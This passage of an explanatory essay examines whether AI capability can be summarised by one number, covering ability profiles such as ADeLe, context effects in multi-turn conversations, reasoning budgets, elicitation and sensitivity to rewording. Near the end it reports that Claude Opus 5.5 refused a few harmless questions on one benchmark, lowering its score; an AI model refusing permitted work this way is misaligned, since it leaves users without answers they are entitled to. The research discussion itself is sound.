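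This evidence is weaker than it looks. With ten models, a correlation of 0.09 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The combined score on all three psychological tests had a correlation of 0.86 with the standard benchmarks, as we would expect if models had one general ability. Still, the puzzles show that a model's rank on standard benchmarks can be a poor guide to its performance on a different kind of task.

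The ADeLe Team also finds it inconsistent to credit models with only one to three abilities while calling their performance "jagged", meaning that they succeed at some very hard tasks and fail at some easy ones. Both descriptions can be right, because the first comes from comparing models with one another and the second from comparing them with people. If every model is good at chemistry and bad at visual puzzles, and newer models are somewhat better at both, one factor could explain nearly all the differences between models. Each model would still be very uneven compared with a person. Human scores can therefore reveal dimensions that are hard to see when analysts compare only models.

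### Rating what tasks demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead fix a list of abilities in advance and rate how much of each one a task requires. Their method, ADeLe, has 18 scales. Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, and five are for areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a task is and how long it would take a competent person, because both can make a task harder without requiring more reasoning or knowledge. A separate figure records how hard the answer is to guess.

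Each scale has a written rubric that describes levels of demand from 0 (none) to 5 or more, with three example questions for each level. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people rated a sample, discussed their differences and agreed on a level for each question. The correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's averaged 0.86.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the ratings with the Sally–Anne task, which psychologists use to test whether someone understands that another person can hold a false belief. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The question is where Sally will look for it when she returns. The task might rate level 4 for modelling other people's minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about what follows from four statements like "all A are B" might rate level 4 for logical reasoning and level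 0 for modelling minds.

A model's ability on a scale is calculated from how its success rate falls as the demand rises. To measure how well Meta's Llama-3.1-405B knows natural science, Zhou and colleagues dropped every question that demanded more of some other ability, which makes it more likely that a failure is due to the science. The model's success rate on the remaining 3,785 questions fell with each increase in level, and they fitted an S-shaped curve to it. The model's ability is the demand at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 4.3. It should therefore succeed on most questions at level 4 and fail most at level 5.

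Llama answered 62% of these questions correctly. If an evaluator repeated the 699 hardest ones 500 times, that percentage would drop below 40%, but Llama's success rate at each level and its estimated ability of 4.3 would stay the same. Unlike the ECI, this estimate also wouldn't change if the evaluator added other models to the comparison, because it uses only Llama's own answers.

An evaluator can then compare a system's abilities with the demands of a new task. Zhou and colleagues give an example with four abilities, shown as system A in the table below. System B is invented for comparison and has the same average.

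| | Ability 1 | Ability 2 | Ability 3 | Ability 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2.25 |
| System B | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Demand of the task | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | |

System A will probably fail, because the task demands level 4 of the second ability and A has only level 2. System B will probably succeed. The averages give no reason to prefer either system, but a reader can predict and explain A's failure from the profiles. This prediction assumes that a surplus in one ability can't make up for a shortage in another, although it can in the four-axis extension of the ECI.

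The profiles of 15 real models also crossed. Knowledge depended mainly on a model's size. Reasoning models did better at logic, working with quantities, picking out relevant information and modelling other minds. Some of these gains appeared even in small reasoning models with limited knowledge. The result on other minds is tentative because it rests on only about 300 questions.

Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check what benchmarks test. They found that a civil-service exam, which its designers describe as a test of logical reasoning, also requires considerable ability on most of the other scales. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks are supposed to measure with those they measure by the team's criteria. The overlap was at most 40%, and nine benchmarks had none. If most benchmarks draw on a mixture of abilities, their scores could rise and fall together even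 though the abilities are separate.

The difficulty of the questions also matters. *ADeLe*, Microsoft's account of the method its researchers helped develop, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one reasoning test and below 15% on a more demanding one. The average of the two scores would be a poor measure of how well the model reasons. Microsoft also reports that the profiles predict success on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o.

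### Equal scores from different abilities

Two models can have different abilities even if they have the same score on every benchmark. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem structural confounding. A benchmark score mixes general ability, skill specific to that benchmark, overlap between questions and side effects of the testing method, and readers can't tell from the score how much each contributes.

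Hardy and colleagues studied more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks. They used the models' answers to individual questions to compare several possible structures of ability. They preferred one with a general factor that affects every question and a separate factor for each benchmark. They argue that if this structure is right, benchmark totals don't contain enough information to recover a model's abilities.

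Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's chance of success depends on its general ability plus its specific skill at the benchmark, minus the difficulty of the question. Model A has a general ability of 2 and a specific skill of 0 on all six benchmarks. Model B has a general ability of 1 and a specific skill of 1 on all six, perhaps because its developer trained it on similar questions. Both sums are 2, so the models have the same expected score on each benchmark. On a new benchmark of difficulty 1, for which neither has any specific skill, A should score 73% and B only 50%. The user could not have predicted this gap from the six scores, whether averaged or taken separately.

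The example shows that such cases are possible, but not how common they are. Hardy and colleagues came closer to answering that by re-ranking the models on the general factor, after allowing for differences in training and in who had submitted each model. The new ranking was similar to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth stayed there. But only one model from the original top 1% remained in the top 1%. A leaderboard could therefore be a bad guide to which model is best even if it is a fair guide to which models are broadly strong.

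They also found a trade-off like the one in Burnell and colleagues' data. Models tuned to follow instructions had more of the skill specific to a test of instruction-following, but less of the skill specific to MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. The gain in instruction-following was very consistent between contributors to the leaderboard, but the loss in reasoning varied a lot, so it is less certain.

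Averaging a profile into one number can also remove its advantage. In 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the breadth of human thinking. Their definition divides intelligence into ten abilities. According to the ADeLe Team, the list follows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the leading account of how human abilities fit together, and the results are combined into a single percentage. If the ten abilities count equally, a system with full marks on five and zero on the other five gets 50%, and so does a system with half marks on all ten. The first system would be useless for any task that needs one of its missing abilities. This weakness is visible in the ten separate results but not in the percentage, which also depends on how much weight each ability receives.

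### The reply: unstable, hard to name and small

Defenders of a single number can accept all these examples and still doubt that the extra dimensions are reliable enough to use. One reason for doubt is that analysts have found one, two, three, four or eight dimensions, depending on the models, the benchmarks and the rule for when to stop adding dimensions. The changing population of models explains some of this variation, but it also means that a profile obtained by factor analysis may soon be out of date.

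Extra dimensions also need more data than is usually available. In the four-axis extension of the ECI, only 6% of the cells in the score matrix have a value, and a typical test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Repeated runs agreed on what the four axes were only after the analysts assumed that human experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The benchmarks that most clearly define the axis for older question-answering tests have no scores for models released after mid-2024, so that axis may partly reflect when evaluators stopped using those tests.

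Hardy and colleagues compared several structures and found that adding dimensions can even make predictions worse. The table gives their results for four of the structures. The error measures how badly a structure reproduces the correlations between questions, so lower is better. The prediction score measures how well a structure predicts answers held back from the fitting, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

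| Structure | Error | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Six unrelated factors | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| Six related factors | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| One general factor and six specific ones | 0.05 | 0.95 |

A statistical model with six related factors, which is what many people mean by an ability profile, reproduced the correlations well but predicted new answers much worse than a single factor did. This is a typical sign of overfitting, in which a flexible model fits noise in the data. A model with a general factor and six specific ones did well on both measures, so the data don't support a single factor alone either.

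The extra dimensions are also hard to interpret. When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, the more flexible structures could still fit well, so a good fit doesn't show that the factors match the abilities the benchmarks are named after. Maimon and colleagues had two language models suggest names for their factors. The factor they call "social and ethical judgment" has no positive loading above 0.38, so it explains at most about 14% of the variance in any task that loads positively on it. One of the two tasks with the highest loadings is MMLU, a general-knowledge test. In Burnell and colleagues' analysis, a test of social bias had one of the highest loadings on the reasoning factor. They suggest that models have to reason to avoid a biased answer, but accept that naming factors is partly subjective.

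The visual puzzles of Haznitrama and colleagues raise the same problem. GPT-5 did much worse than people on the image version, but on a multiple-choice text version that used symbols instead of pictures, it scored 54% and people scored 43%. The comparison is rough because the two versions contain different puzzles, but it suggests that GPT-5's weakness was in reading images rather than in abstract reasoning, the skill the test is supposed to measure.

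The extra dimensions are also often small. Hardy and colleagues describe the general factor as dominant and the benchmark factors as largely residual. The recent Claude models' deficit in maths, for example, is at most one ECI point, which hardly matters to someone tracking AI progress over several years.

ADeLe avoids some of these problems because researchers name and define its scales before testing any model, and adding new models doesn't change them. But people chose the 18 scales, and the ADeLe Team says that the OECD and Google DeepMind have each published a different list of abilities. The team considers the initial choice fairly unimportant, provided that researchers then test which scales help to predict results. Eighteen may be more than necessary, since Zhou and colleagues found that six of the scales predicted success about as well as the full set.

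Estimates for the strongest models also depend on an assumption. The ratings stop at "5 or more", and the best models still often succeeded on questions at that level, so their curves had not fallen to 50%. To complete the curves, Zhou and colleagues assumed that every model's success drops to zero at level 20 and gave that assumption half the total weight in the fit. An ability estimate well above 5 therefore depends much more on this assumption than an estimate of 4.3, which rests mostly on questions the model answered.

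## The case that a score belongs to a model in a setting

An index and an ability profile both treat scores as facts about a model. Some researchers reject this, because evaluators see only what a model writes in reply to a particular input.

### The argument from context

Training fixes a language model's weights, the numbers used to calculate how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Anything in that text can therefore affect the answer, including the instructions, earlier messages and the model's own previous replies.

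The prompt also contains clues about what kind of writing should follow. Models first learn by predicting text from a huge number of people, many of whom make mistakes. To predict a weak student's homework accurately, a model has to predict the errors too. A prompt that resembles such homework may then produce a wrong answer from a model that would answer correctly elsewhere. If so, the same model shows different competence in different settings. Every test has a setting, so each score describes the model in that setting.

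The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made an early version of this argument about GPT-3 in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). Researchers can put food at the end of a maze to find out whether a mouse can solve it. A model trained only to predict text has no comparable incentive to give its best answer. Nostalgebraist therefore preferred tests that supply one, for example by training the model further on the task, and called them "ecological evaluation". With solved examples in its prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task. Either the extra size had added very little, or the prompts had not brought out what GPT-3 could do.

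The same score can also have different causes. A person who gets 50% in a maths test probably knows about half the material. A language model with the same score might be able to solve every problem but write as a student of unspecified skill would, and after one mistake the most consistent continuation may be to repeat it. Some of GPT-3's translation failures had a related cause. Nostalgebraist describes experiments by another pseudonymous writer, janus, in which GPT-3 often didn't attempt the translation and instead produced a blank line or more French. Solved examples helped mainly by making clear that the prompt called for a translation.

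Janus later proposed thinking of such a model as a simulator, which continues a text much as a physics simulation continues a sequence of events. The blog Astral Codex Ten retells one of janus's examples, in which a user got a poor answer to a question, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. On this account, the quality of the answer depends on whose answer the text seems to call for.

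These arguments are about models trained only to predict text. Developers now also train models to follow instructions and solve problems, which is closer to putting food at the end of the maze. Nostalgebraist no longer endorses everything in the essay. A model's answer still depends on the whole input, but experiments are needed to measure how much the surroundings change scores in practice.

### Example order and buggy code

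A fair experiment keeps the task the same and changes only what surrounds it. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), which tests whether models write secure code, does this. Evaluators delete part of a program and ask a model to rewrite it, showing it different amounts of the surrounding project. The context effect is the model's success rate with the extra context minus its rate with the one file alone.

Early work on the order of examples in a prompt found some of the largest effects. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 models four labelled film reviews and asked them to label others as positive or negative. Of the 24 possible orders of the four examples, some led to more than 85% accuracy and others to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. No single order would have been fair to all the models, because the good orders differed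 between them. One order gave 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next largest, and the scores of two sizes of GPT-3 across the 24 orders had a correlation of only 0.05.

The effect is much smaller in later models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open models and GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, but not the full-size model. When they reordered the examples, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 2 points on average, and 2.3 points for GPT-5 nano. That could reverse the ranking of two closely matched models but would rarely put a weak model above a strong one.

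*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that OpenAI's Codex tended to write worse code than it was capable of when the code before it contained subtle mistakes. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), larger versions wrote more correct code overall, but the gap in correctness between buggy and clean prompts grew with size. This fits the idea that models that predict text better also imitate errors better. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) found that a potential bug in the starting code cut success rates from 41–55% to 0.5–3%. That result is harder to interpret, because having to work around the bug made the task harder.

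### Instructions spread over several messages

The best evidence for newer models comes from conversations in which the user supplies the instructions bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. A language model playing the user then supplied at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the task is to work out when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready for a snowball fight, then gives the numbers in later messages.

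The study covered 15 models, six kinds of task and more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Models scored 39% lower on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when they received the original all at once. When they received the same pieces as a list in one message, they kept 95% of their original score, so the new wording explains little of the loss. The models had an advantage in the longer conversations, because they could try several answers and the conversation ended as soon as one was right.

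The earlier conversation can lower a model's score even after the user has supplied everything. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it received the complete list in a single message, but 76.6% when it received the list at the end of a piecemeal conversation. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to answer too early, guess the missing details and then rely too heavily on their own wrong answers.

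Averaged over the tasks, every model kept between 50% and 66% of its score. Ranking the 15 models by their average on the five tasks that all of them took gives similar orders for one message and for several, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. The order changes much more on single tasks. For "Actions", in which a model turns a request into commands for other software, the correlation is only about 0.54. The table shows five of the models' scores on that task (in per cent).

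| Model | One message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Command A | 98.5 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 36.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.5 | 55.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9 | 45.5 |

A company that chose Gemini 2.5 Pro over the much smaller Llama model for its single-message score would have got the worse model for piecemeal requests, even though Gemini was well ahead on average in both settings. These results support using one number for broad rankings more than we would expect from the argument from context, but they also show that the number can fail badly for a particular use.

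The loss has persisted in newer models. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the drop fell from 39% to 33% when Laban's team repeated the test on recent models. On Python programming, some models lost only 10 to 20%. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same kinds of task and measured losses of 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Luna lost the least, although Grok had the best score with complete instructions.

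Other recent tests differ on how robust the leading models are. *MIRAGE* (2026) examines how well AI assistants use earlier evidence as the state of a conversation changes. On its measure of degradation, GPT-5 scored 3.4%, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 11.8%, and five open models scored between 43% and 100%. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o fell from 17.0 points on the first question to 8.8 points two questions later. This is weaker evidence about context, because the follow-up questions may have been different in kind. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found losses on questions that require combining several facts, and letting the models look up documents did not remove those losses.

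A long conversation might also lower a model's score just by adding irrelevant text. Li and colleagues tested this by replacing the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to match the length of the original reply. Both versions raised the final score by about 7 points, so the content of the replies mattered rather than their length. Each original reply was at most 1,000 tokens (word fragments) long, so the result may not hold for very long documents. Across the larger set of conversations, removing the replies raised scores by 22 points on "Actions" but lowered them by 13 points on coding, where earlier drafts were presumably useful.

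### Scores depend on the reasoning budget

The setting also includes a reasoning budget, which limits how much a model may write or how many attempts it may make before the evaluator scores the result. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* already noted that generating several solutions to each problem improved Codex's performance. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

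1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

Suppose model A has a 30% chance of solving each problem on a benchmark at each attempt, and model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. A program checks each attempt, and a problem counts as solved if any attempt passes.

| Attempts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 51% | 50% |
| 4 | 76% | 50% |
| 8 | 94% | 50% |

If each attempt by a given model costs the same, each column is a curve of score against cost. B is clearly better with one attempt, and A is clearly better with four. If A's attempts cost four times as much as B's, one attempt by A costs the same as four by B, and B is still ahead at that budget. An evaluator can publish the score at a fixed cost or the cost of reaching a fixed score, but either figure is one point on the curve, and the choice of point can determine which model ranks first.

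Letting a model reason for longer before a single answer also uses more computation to raise the score, although no simple formula predicts the gain. It may be large in some settings and small in others. In the experiments by Laban and colleagues, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance over several messages as the other models did. Their replies were a third longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more unfounded assumptions. However, this result compares different models rather than one model with different reasoning budgets.

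### Capability as performance under the best elicitation

Defenders of a single number can accept that scores depend on the setting but deny that capability does. They can define a model's capability as the best performance that anyone could elicit from it. If *S*(*m*, *c*) is the average score of model *m* in setting *c*, the model's capability is the largest value of *S*(*m*, *c*) over all permitted settings. A poor result in a confusing conversation then does not show that a model's capability is low, just as a slow run in heavy boots does not show that an athlete's top speed is low.

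The research on conversations partly supports this reply. Laban and colleagues simulated each conversation ten times. When the instructions were spread over several messages, 90th-percentile scores fell by only 16%, but the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but much less reliably.

Further training can also recover much of what is lost. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small models to respond to information given piecemeal as they already did when given it all at once. On maths problems, the models then reached 92 to 100% of their original single-message scores. No stronger model had supplied the final answers, so the researchers call the gap "behavioral rather than capability-bound". In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu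 and colleagues (2026) likewise blame a breakdown between user and model, not a lack of ability. But the training added new weights to the models, and people who use the original versions still get the weaker performance.

The definition also needs a limit on what counts as elicitation. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a program that guesses at random until it is right will get 99% of the questions within 16 attempts each. Evaluators therefore have to cap the number of attempts and the cost, and decide whether to allow further training. The example of models A and B shows that different caps can put different models first. Best elicitation removes the dependence on one prompt, but the result still depends on which settings the evaluators permit.

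Even with clear limits, nobody can be sure of having found the best setting, so a measured score shows only that a model can do at least that well. In their study of example order, Li and colleagues tried 128 random orders and chose the one that did best on practice questions. On classification tasks, the chosen order scored about 99% as high on new questions as the best of the 128. But eight examples can be arranged in 40,320 orders, and the search did not vary the rest of the prompt. The best order for one maths benchmark was also no better than an average one on another, so evaluators would have to repeat the search for each task.

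A comparison between models depends on how much effort went into prompting each one. If a developer spends months finding good prompts for its own model and an afternoon on a rival's, the difference in their scores partly reflects the difference in effort. Nostalgebraist raised the same concern about comparisons between large and small models, and added that when a person keeps improving the prompt, the test measures the person and the model together.

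Most users don't work under the best conditions. Laban and colleagues cite research on real chat logs that found incomplete instructions are common. Their simulated user was less realistic because it revealed one detail at a time, but GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable even when the instructions came in just two messages.

A buyer therefore needs an average over the settings in which people will use the model, weighted by how often each occurs. Suppose that model X scores 95% with the best elicitation and 60% in ordinary use, while model Y scores 90% and 75%. If a company's staff achieve the best elicitation a tenth of the time, they can expect about 64% from X and 77% from Y, so Y is the better choice. Someone assessing whether a determined attacker could misuse model X needs the 95% figure instead, and even that may be too low, because the attacker may find a better setting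 than the evaluator did.

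## What happens to scores when the same task is reworded

Rewording changes a task's phrasing, format or surface details but not what it asks. Someone who can answer a question can normally answer a paraphrase of it, so a measure of ability should give about the same result for both. If the results differ much, a capability number based on one wording per task partly measures the choice of wording.

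A new wording can cause a common shift in the scores, or an interaction that changes the order of the models.

### Large effects in early studies

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only the format of prompts. One format might put "Passage:" and "Answer:" on separate lines, while another might write both in capitals on a single line. For each of 53 tasks, they compared the best and worst of ten randomly chosen formats. The median gap was 7.5 points, and the largest they found was 76 points, for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B.

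Changing the format also changed the ranking of models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the much larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in a different format about 14% of the time. A format that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another.

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions for 39 tasks and tested 20 models. Changing one word could have a large effect. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in requests for a word without a certain letter lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-Large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. For 15 of 25 tasks, they found two valid wordings under which most pairs of models ranked in opposite orders. On one task, T0pp came first of 11 models with one wording and ninth with another.

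These are extreme cases. With about 200 wordings per task there are roughly 20,000 pairs of wordings, and the pair that disagrees most is a poor guide to how much two randomly chosen wordings would disagree. Mizrahi and colleagues also measured how well the model rankings agreed across all the wordings of a task, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on ten simple word tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. The prompts for the harder tasks included an example of the answer format, so confusion about the format may explain some of the disagreement on the simple ones. However, the study also tested different sets of models on the two groups of tasks.

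Larger models of that generation did not always score more consistently across prompts. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the standard deviation of scores across prompts rose from 13.3 points for the smallest Llama-2 chat model to 15.6 for the largest. The largest model scored 45 points higher with its best prompt than with its worst.

### How much of the instability came from scoring

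Some of these effects came from how evaluators scored the answers. Sclar and colleagues mainly scored multiple-choice questions by checking the probability the model gave each option as the next piece of text, and counting the most probable option as its answer. But a model that was about to write "The correct answer is B" may give all the bare options a low probability, and small details of the format can then decide which one ranks highest. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match with the expected text on many of their tasks, which can mark a correct answer wrong because of its format.

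Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the instability remains when scoring is more flexible. They gave seven models the questions from six benchmarks in 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% with the probability method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The ranking of the models was also steadier with the judge, as the table of average rank correlations between templates shows.

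| Benchmark | Probability method, four open models | Judge, same four models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Even with the judge, the order of the four open models on GPQA Diamond depended a good deal on the template. The rank correlation was higher across all seven models, probably because of the gap between the open models and the three stronger commercial ones. Small changes in order also have a large effect on a rank correlation based on only four models.

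A judge isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's. On multiple-choice questions, the judge grades a written reply while the older method uses only probabilities, so some of the gain may come from letting models answer in their own words. Judges can also be biased, but in this case human graders largely agreed with the judge.

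The human grades also show that a model's answers can change with the template even when its average score is steady. On 27% of the human-graded questions, a model was right with some of the 12 templates and wrong with others. The figure for GPQA Diamond was 48%. Average scores barely moved because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

### Paraphrased questions

Hua and colleagues reworded only the instructions around each question. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) reworded the questions instead. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks, and left the answer options unchanged. They then made 1,000 versions of each benchmark by picking a wording at random for every question, and compared 34 models' scores on these versions with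 their scores on the original.

Most models did worse on the reworded questions. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than their typical range on the reworded ones, five scored within it and one scored below it. The order of the models hardly changed. Lunardi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap. It was above 0.9 on all six benchmarks, so if there are no ties, at least 95% of pairs kept their order. The wide spread of the models' average scores, from 24% to 87%, makes this result less impressive, because a loss of a few points can't reverse the order of two models that are 30 points apart.

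*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. This is compatible with the previous result, because a ranking can change often without changing much. Six models form 15 pairs, and if two neighbours swap places, the other 14 pairs keep their order and Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings is still 0.87.

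Romanou and colleagues also tested two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The table shows how many points some of the models lost with the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks. "Padding" means extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. "Additions" include personas and emotional phrases.

| Model | Typos and spacing | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
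|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Typos and odd spacing lowered the scores of all eight models in the study by similar amounts, between 6.5 and 9.4 points. Padding lowered scores by between 0.8 and 21.6 points depending on the model, so it is much more likely to change the models' ranking. Padding had little effect on the commercial models' scores, which suggests that the formatting effects found by Sclar and colleagues have become much smaller in leading models.

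Every model except GPT-5 lost less than 1.2 points on paraphrased questions. GPT-5 might have done better with its full reasoning, which Romanou and colleagues didn't use. They also point out that GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. Real users' messages are likely to be messier.

### Changed names, numbers and irrelevant details

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, into templates with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling in each template 50 times gave 50 versions of the test, which differed in more than phrasing but required the same reasoning steps. A further test added a detail that seemed relevant but did not affect the answer. The table shows results for four of the 25 models, in per cent.

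| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant detail added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers had a modest average effect on scores, although Gemma 2 9B's best and worst results across the 50 versions were more than 12 points apart. Scores fell more when the numbers changed than when only the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops as evidence that the models matched patterns from their training data instead of reasoning.

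That conclusion is too strong for the losses in the middle column. A score of 85% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so Phi-3-mini's loss of 4.3 points could easily be due to chance. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* uses the study to illustrate statistical testing. Mirzadeh and colleagues have since accepted that their results aren't statistically significant under their critics' assumptions, though they dispute those assumptions.

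The irrelevant details had a much larger effect. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

Adding a detail is not strictly rewording, because it changes the information in the question. Some additions are also ambiguous. In one problem, the solver must work out how much more a customer's loaves cost than the muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a reader could reasonably leave out the donated items. The test still separates strong models from weak ones. GPT-4o was about 8 points ahead of Gemma 2 9B on the original questions, but 41 points ahead when they contained irrelevant details.

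OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, handled the irrelevant details best, but its score still fell by almost 19 points. A benchmark that Google researchers published in November 2026 provides more recent evidence on changed details.

### Ceiling and floor

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's ceiling, what it can do at least once, from its floor, what it does every time. The exam's 544 questions are simple for people. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. The variants may have different correct answers, but they require the same skill.

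Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on each of 18 models. From these runs they calculated the usual single-try accuracy and the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on four tries each, or 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model | One try | All 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
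| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 86% when they had to be right all 16 times. Almost every model could get at least one of the 16 right in every family, so that measure hardly distinguished between them.

Some of the gap is arithmetic, because if each try succeeded independently with a probability of 97.8%, all 16 would succeed only 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than that because its failures were concentrated on a few questions, which it got wrong nearly every time. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it answered correctly only sometimes.

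Requiring a model to succeed on all 16 tries instead of one swapped only two pairs of neighbours in the ranking of 18 models. But it made the gaps between models much larger. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on all 16. This matters to a company that wants to automate a process in which one mistake ruins the result. Some of the gap has little to do with ability, since Opus would have scored 4.4 points higher on the stricter measure if it hadn't refused a few harmless questions.

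Failing one question in a family was only a weak sign that a model would fail the others. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failure had only one troublesome question, and it was often the same one for many models. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although it had passed a manual check for ambiguity. Surface details apparently made that variant harder for most models, which again lowers scores but has little effect on the ranking.

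Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of their test models had failed, so the results don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, but Kelly and colleagues didn't test whether people's answers would stay consistent over repeated tries and variants.

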